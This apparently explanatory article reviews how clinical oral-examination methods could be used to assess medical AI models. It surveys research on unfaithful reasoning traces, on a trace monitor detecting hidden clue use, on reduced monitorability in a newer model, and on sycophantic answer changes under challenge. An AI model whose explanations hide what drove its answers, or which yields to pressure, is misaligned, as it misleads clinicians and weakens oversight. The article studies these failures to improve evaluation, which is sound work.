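In one question, a 19-year-old woman with signs of anorexia collapses at cheerleading practice, arrives at hospital alert and oriented, and refuses fluids and meals. The model has to choose the best long-term treatment. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer most, with an effect of 0.32, but none of its explanations mentioned this. Almost all of them mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10. The family doctors in Plymouth made a similar mistake when they overestimated the influence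 of family history.

Matton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes when rewriting the questions, and that their method can fail when several pieces of information tend to occur together. They removed clinical facts without replacing them because it is hard to know how much difference a small change in, say, a measure of heart function should make.

### What the 23.3% figure measures

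In the September preprint *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) used a simpler method. They gave six models 150 MedQA questions and asked each model for its reasoning, the key clinical concepts behind its answer, and the answer. They then deleted the cited concepts from the question one at a time and asked it again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. The figure was 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong.

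Bolla and colleagues call this a "correctness paradox" and suggest that models may reach correct answers by shortcuts and then add plausible reasons. A less worrying explanation is that an easy exam question often describes several signs of the same disease, so deleting one leaves enough for a correct diagnosis. A model that used all the signs would then still get a low score. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, scored 3.5% on the easy questions and 38.2% on the hard ones, as one would expect if the easy ones contained more redundant signs. Bolla and colleagues list this redundancy as a limitation of their method and propose deleting several concepts together in future work.

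Chance could have the opposite effect, making answers change when the deletion did nothing. Bolla and colleagues could have checked this, because they also ran every unchanged question ten times. But they used those runs to measure how consistent the models were, and didn't subtract chance changes from the 23.3%.

One can estimate how often a model's answer would change by chance from how often it repeated its usual answer. If that share is m on average, two runs of the same five-option question should disagree at least 1 − m of the time and at most 1 − m² − (1 − m)²/4. The table compares this range with how often answers changed after the deletions, assuming that the runs after the deletions were as random as the repeated ones.

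| Model | Runs giving the usual answer | Changes expected by chance | Changes after a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 8–15% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 83% | 17–30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 92% | 8–15% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91% | 9–17% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 96% | 4–8% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 73% | 27–45% | 28% |

Chance alone could account for all the changes in three of the six models, but the deletions seem to have had some effect on the other three. Chance may also help to explain the "paradox", since models' answers presumably vary more on questions they get wrong. Inconsistent answers would change more often whatever anyone deleted. That could explain a result that Bolla and colleagues treat as a sign that consistency is misleading: the models' answers changed more often after a deletion when the models were less consistent to begin with.

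Bolla and colleagues' worked example raises another doubt. A newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and the question asks what her doctors are most likely to find. GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone and cited five concepts, including DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. The model had inferred these two diagnoses. Neither term appears in the case as printed, so deleting them should have left the text unchanged. Yet the paper reports that the answer changed after each deletion, and it counts both diagnoses as genuine causes. In another test, the researchers only reworded the same question, and the model's answer changed for one of the three new versions.

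The 23.3% is therefore too high if it includes chance changes, and too low if it misses findings that other findings could replace. It's also slightly off as a total, because the preprint's scores for the individual models average 25%. Most of the models are small or fairly old. The preprint still suggests that clinicians shouldn't assume a model needed every finding it cites, but the same is true of a doctor who gives five good reasons for a diagnosis.

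Bolla and colleagues also found that when they ran the same question repeatedly, the lists of key concepts from any one model overlapped by only 3% to 13% on average. Differences in wording must explain some of this, because the models' longer explanations were much more alike. Still, an examiner who reads a single list of reasons is seeing one of many that the model could have produced for the same patient.

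### When a trace has to contain the reasoning

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is more optimistic about traces. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) compares the trace to a scratchpad. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, so there is no strong reason to expect the hint to appear in its trace. If a task is too complicated for that, the model has to write out some of its reasoning, which a reader can then inspect.

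METR also objects that in multiple-choice tests a model may guess the hinted answer without using the hint. It therefore used difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and kept only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts. It then gave the model a clue to the answer. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others required the model to solve a puzzle or do a calculation. If the model then answered correctly, it must have used the clue.

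In 21,272 runs where the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning, METR found only three traces that plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for working it out, and even those may have been labelling errors. METR's standard, which accepts either, is more generous than Anthropic's. In METR's illustration, a trace passes if it works through the calculation in the clue but attributes the instructions to a dream. When METR required traces to acknowledge the clue, models often failed, even with complex clues.

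METR then gave another model the problem and the trace, without the clue, and asked it to judge whether the first model had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs without one. It did almost as well when the clue was simple.

These results are strong evidence about the mathematics problems, though METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. The results apply less well to the case of the breathless man. Models don't need to write anything down to understand "likely chest infection". The models also couldn't solve METR's problems without the clues, so a trace that relied on a clue would lack a proper solution, which made the reliance easier to detect. In the breathless man's case, a model could write a complete and respectable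 argument for a chest infection from the fever and crackles, whether or not it had relied on the letter.

Traces may be more informative about harder clinical tasks, such as adjusting a dose for a patient's weight and kidney function, or working out the order of events in a long record. The newer replication found a similar division between simple and complex hints. With complex hints, models chose the hinted answer about as often as they did with no hint. But they may have been unable to work out the hints, and the result doesn't show what their traces would have contained if they had.

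Even when a trace contains the reasoning, people may disagree about whether it is sound. In *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors*, Pungitore, Yadav and colleagues (2025) had three small models classify intensive-care patients by the breathing support they had received. Two reviewers checked the traces for faulty logic, and two for errors corrected without comment and unacknowledged shortcuts. Agreement between the reviewers was generally low, although they were on the research team and had definitions to work from.

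Many medical researchers nevertheless treat a trace as showing how a model reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 16 of 42 recent medical AI papers using chain-of-thought reasoning did so. Traces can also become less informative from one model to the next. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had reduced monitorability, meaning that its reasoning revealed less about what the model was doing.

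### The explanation an examiner would actually get

An examiner who asks a model "Why did you choose this?" will usually get an after-the-fact explanation. None of the main experiments tested such explanations directly. Anthropic, Young and METR studied traces. Matton and colleagues and Bolla and colleagues studied reasoning that the models wrote in the same response as the answer. Young's counts for the visible answers are the nearest equivalent, but nobody had asked those models to explain their answers.

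*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats reasoning traces and other explanations in ordinary language as separate forms with different strengths and weaknesses, so a result for one may not apply to the other. An after-the-fact explanation could be better than the trace if the examiner's question prompts the model to mention the letter, but worse if the software has deleted the trace or the model writes a conventional argument for the treatment. The studies of introspection give little reason to assume that an after-the-fact explanation will be accurate.

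A hospital could find out by combining the two procedures. It would first run the case with and without each important item, as in the invented example, and then return to the original conversation and ask the model for its reasons. It should ask several times from the same point, because the reasons may vary. If deleting the letter's phrase halves the discharge rate but the model almost never mentions the letter, the hospital will know not to rely on its explanations of similar cases. If the model regularly mentions the letter, the hospital should also try some cases in which the letter has no effect, to check whether the model mentions it anyway.

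## Follow-up questions: challenges and "what if"

Most examiners question a doctor further after the first explanation. Some dispute the decision, and some ask what the doctor would have done with a slightly different patient. Brown and colleagues include a challenge among their sample questions: "Some might argue with your decision – how might you engage them?" A trainee who has thought about the case can defend the decision, say what it depends on, or admit that the objection is good.

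An examiner learns little from a challenge if the trainee simply agrees with whoever is filling in the form. UBC CPD, which runs continuing education for doctors at the University of British Columbia, tells assessors who disagree with a candidate to present their view as their own and not as the "correct" one. The candidate must sign the form but can record a disagreement on it. In Alberta, CPSA's *Chart Review & Chart Stimulated Recall* (2021) tells supervisors to begin with open questions and ask them without judgement.

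A language model has no career to protect, but it may also give way when challenged because of sycophancy, the tendency to shift its answer towards what the questioner seems to want. Suppose an examiner tells the model that some doctors would have admitted the breathless man, and the model replies that admission would be safer. The examiner may not be able to tell from the reply whether the model reconsidered the crackles in his lungs or only responded to the disagreement.

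### Changing an answer without new facts

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how often disagreement alone changes a diagnosis. Nine models ranked their five most likely diagnoses for 1,391 cases from medical exam questions and published case reports. Another model, playing the patient, then replied three times without adding any symptoms or test results. In some conversations the patient insisted on a particular wrong diagnosis, and in others only expressed mild doubt or asked a neutral question.

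When the patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis, the models adopted it 23.2% of the time and switched to a third diagnosis another 19.5% of the time. Some patients claimed to have diseases that the researchers had made up. Gemma-3-27B, a public model from Google, accepted these claims in half the conversations, while Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

An examiner's challenge is more like the mild doubt, which mentioned no diagnosis and changed the models' leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average. Models were only a little less likely to give up a diagnosis when they were confident in it. MedGemma-27B, a version of Gemma with extra medical training, gave up 1.9% of its most confident diagnoses after neutral questions and 26.7% after mild doubt. Llama-3.1-8B gave up 93.5% of its most confident diagnoses after mild doubt.

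Many of these changes may have been improvements, because about 62% of the cases came from a collection so difficult that models often get the diagnosis wrong at first. But every model became less accurate on the easier exam questions. When the patient proposed a wrong diagnosis close to the right one, accuracy fell by 11.3 to 31.9 percentage points. The two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, each lost about 12 points. These are net losses, so a model that lost 12 points may have abandoned 15 correct diagnoses in every 100 cases and corrected 3 wrong ones. Manoranjan and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, which might have affected the results.

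Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, found much lower rates. They asked five public models 500 questions about health, such as what causes a disease or how doctors treat it, and challenged only the correct answers. The models abandoned 7.0% of these for the user's false claim, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. The questions probably explain part of the gap between the two studies. A reference book can settle what causes a disease, but a list of symptoms may fit several diagnoses, so a model has more reason to doubt its first choice.

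Models were also more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user claimed to be a physician (9.0%) than when the user claimed to be a layperson (5.1%). A hospital examiner testing how readily a model changes its answers when challenged should therefore avoid mentioning any qualifications.

Models gave up 5.7% of correct answers when the user cited several invented sources, compared with 8.7% when the user offered no evidence. Invented sources had the opposite effect when the false claim came with the original question. In the reasoning traces that Ping and colleagues analysed, models spent more of their reasoning on checking the user's evidence if they had already answered. An objection with some content may be a better test than "Are you sure?", because it gives the model something to assess.

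The traces also suggest that asking a model to reflect on its answer may be risky. Models gave way less than 2% of the time when they spent little of their reasoning revisiting their own answer, and about 77% of the time when they spent over 40% of it doing so. But the reflection may not have caused the change, since a model already moving towards the user's view would naturally write more about what was wrong with its own.

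### Telling a correction from a concession

Ping and colleagues left out wrong first answers, so their results can't show whether a challenge also helps models correct mistakes. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) had challenged both right and wrong answers to questions from mathematics and medicine. According to *FIGS* (2026), the challenges came in four strengths. The weakest was a plain contradiction, and the others added a claim of expertise, then an argument, then an invented citation.

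Fanous and colleagues found that models went from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5% of cases and from right to wrong in 14.7%. They reported these rates separately but counted both as sycophancy, for a total of about 58%. *FIGS*, which proposes a different test, objects that this makes no distinction between correcting a mistake after a valid challenge and yielding to pressure. The objection is fair, but a change to the right answer isn't always a sign of good judgement, because a model that always gave way when challenged would correct all its mistakes and also abandon all its correct answers.

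An examiner can distinguish between these by challenging correct and incorrect decisions in the same words. Suppose a panel of doctors has agreed on the right decision in 100 cases, and each of two models gets 80 of them right. After every decision, the examiner writes, "Some doctors would disagree with this. What is your final decision?" The results, which are invented, might look like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
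|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions changed | 16 of 80 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Wrong decisions changed | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| All decisions changed | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Wrong changed minus correct changed | 0 | 75 points |
| Correct decisions afterwards, at most | 68 | 92 |

Model A changed its decisions regardless of whether they were right, while Model B mostly changed the ones that were wrong. An overall rate would make the models look equally easy to sway, because both changed 20 decisions. A hospital would need more than 20 wrong decisions to measure precisely how much more often a model changes wrong decisions than right ones. With these numbers, the 95% range for that difference in Model A runs from about −20 to +20 percentage points.

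The examiner has to word the challenge the same way for correct and incorrect decisions, because different wording could give away the answer. If the examiner challenged correct decisions politely and incorrect ones firmly, a model that only responded to firmness would appear to have good judgement. The hospital should also return to the same point in each conversation and ask only "What is your final decision?" Some answers will change even without a challenge, and the hospital can subtract those changes from the results for correct and incorrect decisions separately.

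A model's response to a challenge may also depend on whether it can see its earlier answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*. Models were less likely to change an answer when they could see that they had given it, but they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted that answer. An examiner who challenges a model in the original conversation will see the combined effect of these two tendencies.

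After this control, the examiner can try objections of different quality. "Crackles also occur in heart failure, and nobody has taken a chest X-ray" is a reason to reconsider sending the man home. "A colleague of mine disagrees" is a much weaker reason, unless the colleague has seen something in the notes. If the model changes its decision equally often after both, the quality of the objection doesn't seem to affect its decision.

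The examiner should ask for the model's reasons before challenging its decision, because after a challenge the model may explain a different decision. The examiner can then try one challenge, go back to the point just after the explanation, and try another without the model having any record of the first. This isn't possible with a doctor, who would remember the first challenge.

### Asking about a patient who did not exist

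Examiners disagree about whether to ask doctors "What if …?" Brown and colleagues want assessors to ask only about the actual patient, although they admit that trainers may find it hard to resist asking "What if …?" They allow the question "What is your next step?"

Some of the standard worksheets also keep to the actual patient. One from ACGME, adapted from Schipper and Ross's 2010 worksheet for family medicine residents, has questions about which tests and treatments the resident considered but decided against, and why. CPSA's guide for supervisors has similar ones. These are close to questions about what would have changed the decision, but the doctor can answer them by describing what happened.

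*Random case analysis* (Morgan and Ingham, 2013) recommends making hypothetical questions a core part of the interview. The method is a form of CSR for trainee family doctors in Australia, in which the supervisor picks the records at random. In one example, a trainee has diagnosed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, in a 38-year-old man who has had upper abdominal pain for three months. The supervisor might ask what the trainee would have done if the man had been 65, or if the pain had come with sweating.

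Morgan and Ingham also suggest questions about the doctor and the clinic. What if the trainee had not seen a patient with a missed heart attack two weeks earlier? What if there had been no drug samples in the cupboard? The answers aren't in a medical textbook, because the questions concern influences on the doctor that are unrelated to the patient's condition. They resemble asking a model what it would have recommended without the referral letter.

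Part of the disagreement is about purpose. Morgan and Ingham's method is mainly for teaching, and *Adaptive Expertise in Continuing Pharmacy Professional Development* recommends "what if" questions to pharmacists for a similar purpose, to help learners notice which features of a case matter. But hypothetical questions are also used in assessment. The American obstetricians' board changes details of patients in its certifying examination.

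A better reason for caution is that examiners can rarely check the answers. If the trainee says he would have sent a 65-year-old for more tests, the supervisor can't make the patient 65 and repeat the consultation. An older man with the same pain may come in next month, but he will differ in other ways, and the trainee may remember the discussion. An examiner can check a model's answer with a re-run test.

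### Scoring a model's predictions

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) introduced a related test for explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* A reader sees a model's explanation of one answer and uses it to predict the model's answers to similar questions. The more of these predictions are right, the better the explanation describes how the model behaves. An examiner who asks "What would have changed your decision?" can have the model make the predictions itself and score them in much the same way:

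score = altered cases in which the prediction matches the later decision / all altered cases

Suppose the examiner lists ten changes to the breathless man's file and asks the model, in the original conversation, what it would recommend after each one. The hospital then runs each altered file 20 times in new sessions and records the more common recommendation. It also asks an outside predictor, which could be a doctor or a different model, to read the original file and recommendation and make the same ten predictions. (The results are invented but agree with those of the earlier re-run test.)

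| Change to the file | Model's prediction | Outsider's prediction | Later decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter no longer suggests a diagnosis | Discharge | Discharge | Admit |
| Letter says "likely heart failure" | Discharge | Admit | Admit |
| No fever | Admit | Admit | Discharge |
| Swollen ankles | Admit | Admit | Admit |
| Low blood oxygen | Admit | Admit | Admit |
| Aged 41 | Discharge | Discharge | Discharge |
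| A woman | Discharge | Discharge | Discharge |
| Allergic to penicillin | Discharge | Discharge | Discharge |
| Lives alone | Discharge | Admit | Discharge |
| Notes in a different order | Discharge | Discharge | Discharge |
| **Correct predictions** | **7** | **7** | |

The model's score is 0.7, which sounds respectable. But someone who predicted "no change" every time would score 0.6, because only four of the changes altered the decision. One can allow for this in the same way that kappa allows for chance agreement:

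improvement over "no change" = (score − "no change" score) / (1 − "no change" score)

The score here is (0.7 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 0.25, so the model achieved a quarter of the possible improvement. The outsider did equally well, so the score is not evidence that the model has introspective access. Ten cases are too few to be sure, since 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

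The individual mistakes are more informative than the total. The model had attributed its recommendation to the fever and the crackles, and its three wrong predictions are the ones someone who believed that explanation would make. It predicted that the fever would affect the recommendation and the letter wouldn't. The outsider also overestimated the fever's effect but guessed that a letter suggesting heart failure would change the recommendation.

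The score depends heavily on which changes the examiner chooses. If nine of the ten had been as trivial as reordering the notes, answering "no change" every time would have scored 0.9, and the model could hardly have done better. A useful set includes changes that should alter the decision, changes that shouldn't, and some, like the letter, that the examiner suspects have more influence than they should.

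### Letting the model choose the change

"What would have changed your decision?" is harder than the questions in the table because the model must come up with the change itself. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a preprint from September, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models a version of this task. They are the researchers who deleted the concepts that models cited in their explanations, and they again used 150 medical exam questions.

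After a model had answered a question, the researchers picked one of the other options as a target. The model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make the target correct, rewrite the question and answer it again. In one example, the correct first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, was 1,500 units for a man weighing 50 kg, and the target was 3,000 units. MedGemma-27B doubled the man's weight to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose, and then chose the target.

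Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) succeeded. MedGemma succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts, but no other model exceeded 25.3%. A version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 81.6% of the original questions correctly but made a valid change in only 10.0% of its attempts.

In 385 of the failed attempts, the model changed the case but still gave its original answer. An examiner should worry most about these because the model had, in effect, wrongly predicted its own decision. In another 175, the answer changed, but the model had altered more of the case than necessary. If an examiner only wants to know whether models can predict what will change their answers, these 175 count as successes, which raises the total to 403 out of 900, or about 45%. In most of the remaining failures, the model restated the target answer without changing the medical facts.

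Parts of the task were also unfair. One question described a 24-year-old man with patches of inflammation in his bowel and asked which finding was most specific to his condition. GPT-4o-mini had to change the case so that a different finding would be correct. It changed the man to a woman, which made no difference. This was a poor attempt, but a good one would probably have required giving the patient another disease. The researchers had chosen the target answer only because it was the first option that differed from the model's answer, whereas a doctor asked what would have changed a decision can usually pick an alternative they nearly chose.

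Purkayastha and colleagues didn't have any model suggest changes on another model's behalf, so there is no outside predictor for comparison. MedGemma may have done best because of its medical knowledge rather than any insight into its own decisions. No clinician checked the results. GPT-4o-mini, one of the six models tested, judged whether the changes were plausible in 837 of the 900 attempts.

In the same preprint, the researchers also tested changes that should usually make no difference, putting descriptions such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of every question, even when the patient was a 25-year-old woman. The answer changed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. Chance alone might have changed between 12% and 22%, judging by how often these models repeated their usual answers in the researchers' other preprint. But the figures for individual models average 36%, which is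 hard to reconcile with the 20.3%, so it isn't clear how much effect the descriptions had.

### What a missing test would have changed

Even examiners who avoid hypothetical patients ask doctors about missing information. Brown and colleagues' questions include "What other information could have been useful?", and the ACGME and CPSA forms both have a question about what the doctor wishes they had known about the patient. If a doctor mentions a scan, that suggests it might have changed the decision.

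In an October study, *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) checked claims about whether a missing test would change an AI prediction. A small neural network predicted whether people with mild cognitive impairment, which can precede dementia, would develop Alzheimer's disease within three years. Language models then wrote reports explaining its predictions to doctors, and some of the reports made such claims.

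Kamalov used people's complete records and hid up to four items: a brain MRI, a PET scan for amyloid (a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease), spinal fluid tests and a genetic test. Kamalov counted an item as mattering if restoring it moved the predicted probability by at least 10 percentage points. The table gives the share of the language models' claims that were correct.

| Instructions to the language model | Three small public models | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
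|---|---|---|
| No mention that tests were missing | 38.7% | 16.8% |
| A list of the missing tests | 26.8% | 6.3% |
| A form with a space for each missing test | 40.5% | 81.5% |
| The same form, with wrong claims sent back for correction | 69.4% | 99.9% |

Kamalov's counts imply that "no change" would have been right for about 74% of the public models' claims and 83% of Claude's. These baselines combine all four sets of instructions, so they are only a rough guide to each row. The public models never reached their baseline. They claimed that a missing test would change the prediction 71% of the time, when it would have done so 26% of the time. Claude's 81.5% is much higher than the public models' scores, but it is about what Claude would have scored by always writing "no change".

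The language models were describing the neural network's prediction, not one of their own, so these results don't measure introspective access. They still matter for hospitals, because a chatbot may often pass on the output of another program, such as a risk calculator. A doctor who then asks the chatbot whether a scan would have made a difference may get a confident answer even though the chatbot has no way to determine this.

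Claude's 99.9% came from checking each claim against the hidden test result and sending back the wrong ones. A clinic couldn't do that for a patient who has never had the scan. It could instead run the neural network with a range of plausible scan results and have the language model report how often the prediction changed.

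## Choosing cases and scoring an AI system's answers

No published study appears to have put an AI system through chart-stimulated recall or case-based discussion, with an examiner asking it about advice it gave on a real patient. But researchers have adapted other clinical examinations for models, and several have marked models' written reasoning on scales made for doctors. A hospital that wanted to run the interview could borrow from this work but would have to avoid some of its mistakes.

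### Clinical examinations that models have taken

*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) adapts the viva for language models. A model reads a short description of a simulated patient, asks for the history, examination findings and tests it wants, and then gives a diagnosis. The best of the six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got its leading diagnosis exactly right in 35% of cases when it had to gather the information itself, and in 69% when it had all the information from the start. The examiner is a program that supplies findings, so nobody asks the model to defend a decision. *LLM-Mini-CEX* (2023) reworks a form that assessors use while watching a doctor with a patient for use on models' diagnostic conversations. It doesn't question the model about an earlier decision either.

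Studies of written reasoning come closer to the interview. *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (Cabral, Restrepo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with 39 doctors in Boston. Each doctor worked through one of 20 simulated cases in four stages, and GPT-4 did all 20, according to Healio's *ChatGPT demonstrates greater clinical reasoning vs physicians* (2024). The researchers marked the answers on the Revised-IDEA scale (R-IDEA), which gives up to 10 points for a summary of the case, a list of possible diagnoses, an explanation of the leading one and a discussion of the alternatives.

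Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues later gave the same cases to o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). The table combines their count of perfect scores with the medians and error rates from MDedge's summary of the GPT-4 study, *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test*.

| | Median score (out of 10) | Perfect scores | Responses with incorrect reasoning |
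|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 8 | 16 of 80 | 2.8% |
| Attending physicians | 9 | 28 of 80 | 12.5% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 47 of 80 | 13.8% |
| o1-preview | 10 | 78 of 80 | – |

GPT-4 made more reasoning errors than the attending physicians, who are fully trained, but the difference was about one response in 80. The residents had the lowest scores but by far the fewest errors, possibly because they wrote less. Doctors earn points for what they document, so shorter answers would tend to score lower while also containing fewer mistakes.

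The prompt for o1-preview also asked for a summary of the problem, a ranked list of diagnoses and a justification, which nearly matches the scale's headings. A model will usually supply everything it is asked for, whereas a busy doctor may think of an alternative diagnosis and not write it down. A scale on which one model gets full marks 78 times out of 80 also can't show whether the next model is any better.

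Newer models still make mistakes in their reasoning. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) combined R-IDEA with a search for errors in the reasoning traces of 17 models, and found errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations (8.8%). The most common errors were ending the search for information too soon, settling on a diagnosis too soon and sticking to a first impression. The error rate was 1.7% each for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM 5, and 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B. Each model had about 60 evaluations, so 1.7% means one response with an error, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

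A model can also give wrong reasons for a correct answer. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found flawed rationales behind correct diagnoses from medical images. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) examined models' correct answers to Spain's entrance examination for specialist training and their reasons for rejecting the other options. Qwen3-8B rejected an option for a wrong reason in 38% of its correct answers, and three larger models did so in 13% to 19%. In one example, the model's reason contradicted the fact that pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs) is a classic cause of clubbed fingers.

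### Good final answers and weak lists of alternatives

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. They used 29 published cases that reveal the patient's details in stages, with questions on the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions a doctor should be considering), tests, the final diagnosis, treatment and miscellaneous topics. The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions.

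That figure sounds worse than it is because the model had to select every correct option on each question, and a single mistake made the whole answer a failure. A model that judged each of eight options correctly 80% of the time, independently, would fail 83% of such questions (1 − 0.8⁸). Rao and colleagues also report average accuracy, which seems to give partial credit. In their regression, average accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower for the differential than for the final diagnosis, which is still a large gap.

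Their summary score needs some care too. They plot a model's accuracy in the five areas as a five-sided figure and divide its area by that of a perfect score:

score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

Rao and colleagues value this score because it separates the models more widely than average accuracy does, but most of the extra spread comes from multiplication. Accuracy ran from 0.81 to 0.90, and the score from about 0.64 to 0.78. A model with the same accuracy in all five areas would score the square of that accuracy, so 0.81 would become 0.66 and 0.90 would become 0.81. The two measures also rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

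The researchers switched off the models' reasoning settings, and no doctors answered the same questions for comparison. The difference between the stages is still useful to an examiner, because a model that names the right disease may be poor at identifying what else the patient could have. The examiner should therefore spend some time on "What else did you consider?"

### Long lists and fluent prose

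In the best-known result from the o1-preview research, the model scored 89% on treatment decisions and doctors with ordinary resources scored 34%. These figures come from the version *Science* published in 2026. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter by allenlimd responding to the research, argues that the marking scheme mostly measures how many things an answer lists. One question, about unexplained weight loss, offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts nothing for unnecessary tests. An abdominal scan earns one point, as does asking whether the patient can afford food.

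Another part of the study shows the same weakness. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy. It received one point out of two, for a "helpful" plan. In a case-based discussion, a trainee who proposed that biopsy would have to justify it.

The letter points out that the model's advantage was smaller or absent in the experiments that depended less on long lists. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because those experiments also used different cases and tasks. A fairer comparison would set the same length limit for doctors and models and deduct points for anything harmful or wasteful.

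Fluency can mislead raters even when the answers are equally long. *From Small to Large* (2026), which calls fluency "a poor guide to correctness", prints the answers of a smaller and a larger Qwen model to one medical question. Both explanations are confident, well written and similar in form, but they differ on one anatomical fact, which makes one answer right and the other wrong. The paper says that wrong answers from the models it tested typically take this form.

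Examiners learn to treat hesitation as a sign of doubt, which is sometimes fair, although Reddy and colleagues warned that it penalises residents working in a second language. A model writes fluently whether it is right or wrong, so its fluency is almost useless for judging its answers, but examiners may still be impressed by it out of habit. A model's confidence is no better a guide. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, models were about as confident in correct answers when they gave a faulty reason for rejecting another option as when all their reasons were sound.

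One remedy is to have raters look for particular things. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for a scale with 13 items, such as recognising uncertainty and preparing for treatment to fail. Raters must score each item 1, 2 or 3 by matching the answer to written descriptions of each score, instead of forming a general impression. The scale explicitly measures the quality of the written reasoning, not its faithfulness. The results are due in winter 2027. Raters using the tool for doctors on which the scale is based reached a weighted kappa of 0.56, which is moderate agreement, so detailed descriptions would probably help but not eliminate disagreement between raters.

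### Using another model as the rater

Agha and colleagues estimate that a clinician needs 15 to 20 minutes to rate one answer on their scale. Researchers with thousands of answers therefore often use another model to rate them, which is quick and cheap but may judge reasoning poorly.

*The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students* compared GPT-4's ratings of medical students with doctors' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 6. The median score for clinical reasoning was 5 from GPT-4 and 4 from the doctors. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, was 0.03. GPT-4 gave at least half of the students exactly 5, so its ratings could hardly distinguish between them. It also rated the students' notes and treatment plans higher than the doctors did, but not their history-taking.

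GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may be better raters. But some of their biases could remain even if their medical knowledge improves. Agha and colleagues cite research in which models favoured answers from their own family, by as much as 10 points on one set of medical conversations, and other work in which models preferred AI-written treatment plans. Model raters tend to agree with experts on the overall score but not on subtle items, which may matter most to patients. The model that marked the Spanish examination answers also sometimes misunderstood a reason for rejecting an option with a "not" in it, so it counted sound reasons as wrong.

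Agha and colleagues plan to have two models rate each answer, and a third if the first two differ by more than a point on any item. No model will rate answers from its own family. The raters will score the first turn before they see the second, in which the model being tested criticises its own answer, because a good self-criticism might raise the score for the original reasoning.

The researchers will also judge model raters by their agreement with human raters rather than by correlation. A model that scores every answer two points higher than the doctors do correlates perfectly with them but is wrong every time. The researchers will use model raters on a larger set of cases only if weighted kappa reaches 0.60 and the intraclass correlation exceeds 0.75. Most of the chosen raters are older than the models they will rate, though, and an older model may miss an error that a better one makes.

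A hospital can check any rater, human or model, by planting errors in the explanations being rated. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) has a model write a correct answer with a deliberately false explanation, then tests whether a model rater notices. If a hospital mixed 20 such explanations with real ones and its raters caught 14, they would be missing about 30% of errors of that kind. If they also found 14 errors in the real explanations, the true number of errors there would probably be nearer 20.

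### Drawing cases from the log

The methods needed to interview an AI system about its own cases now exist. This section proposes a way to combine them, based on evidence about doctors and models, though nobody appears to have tried the full procedure.

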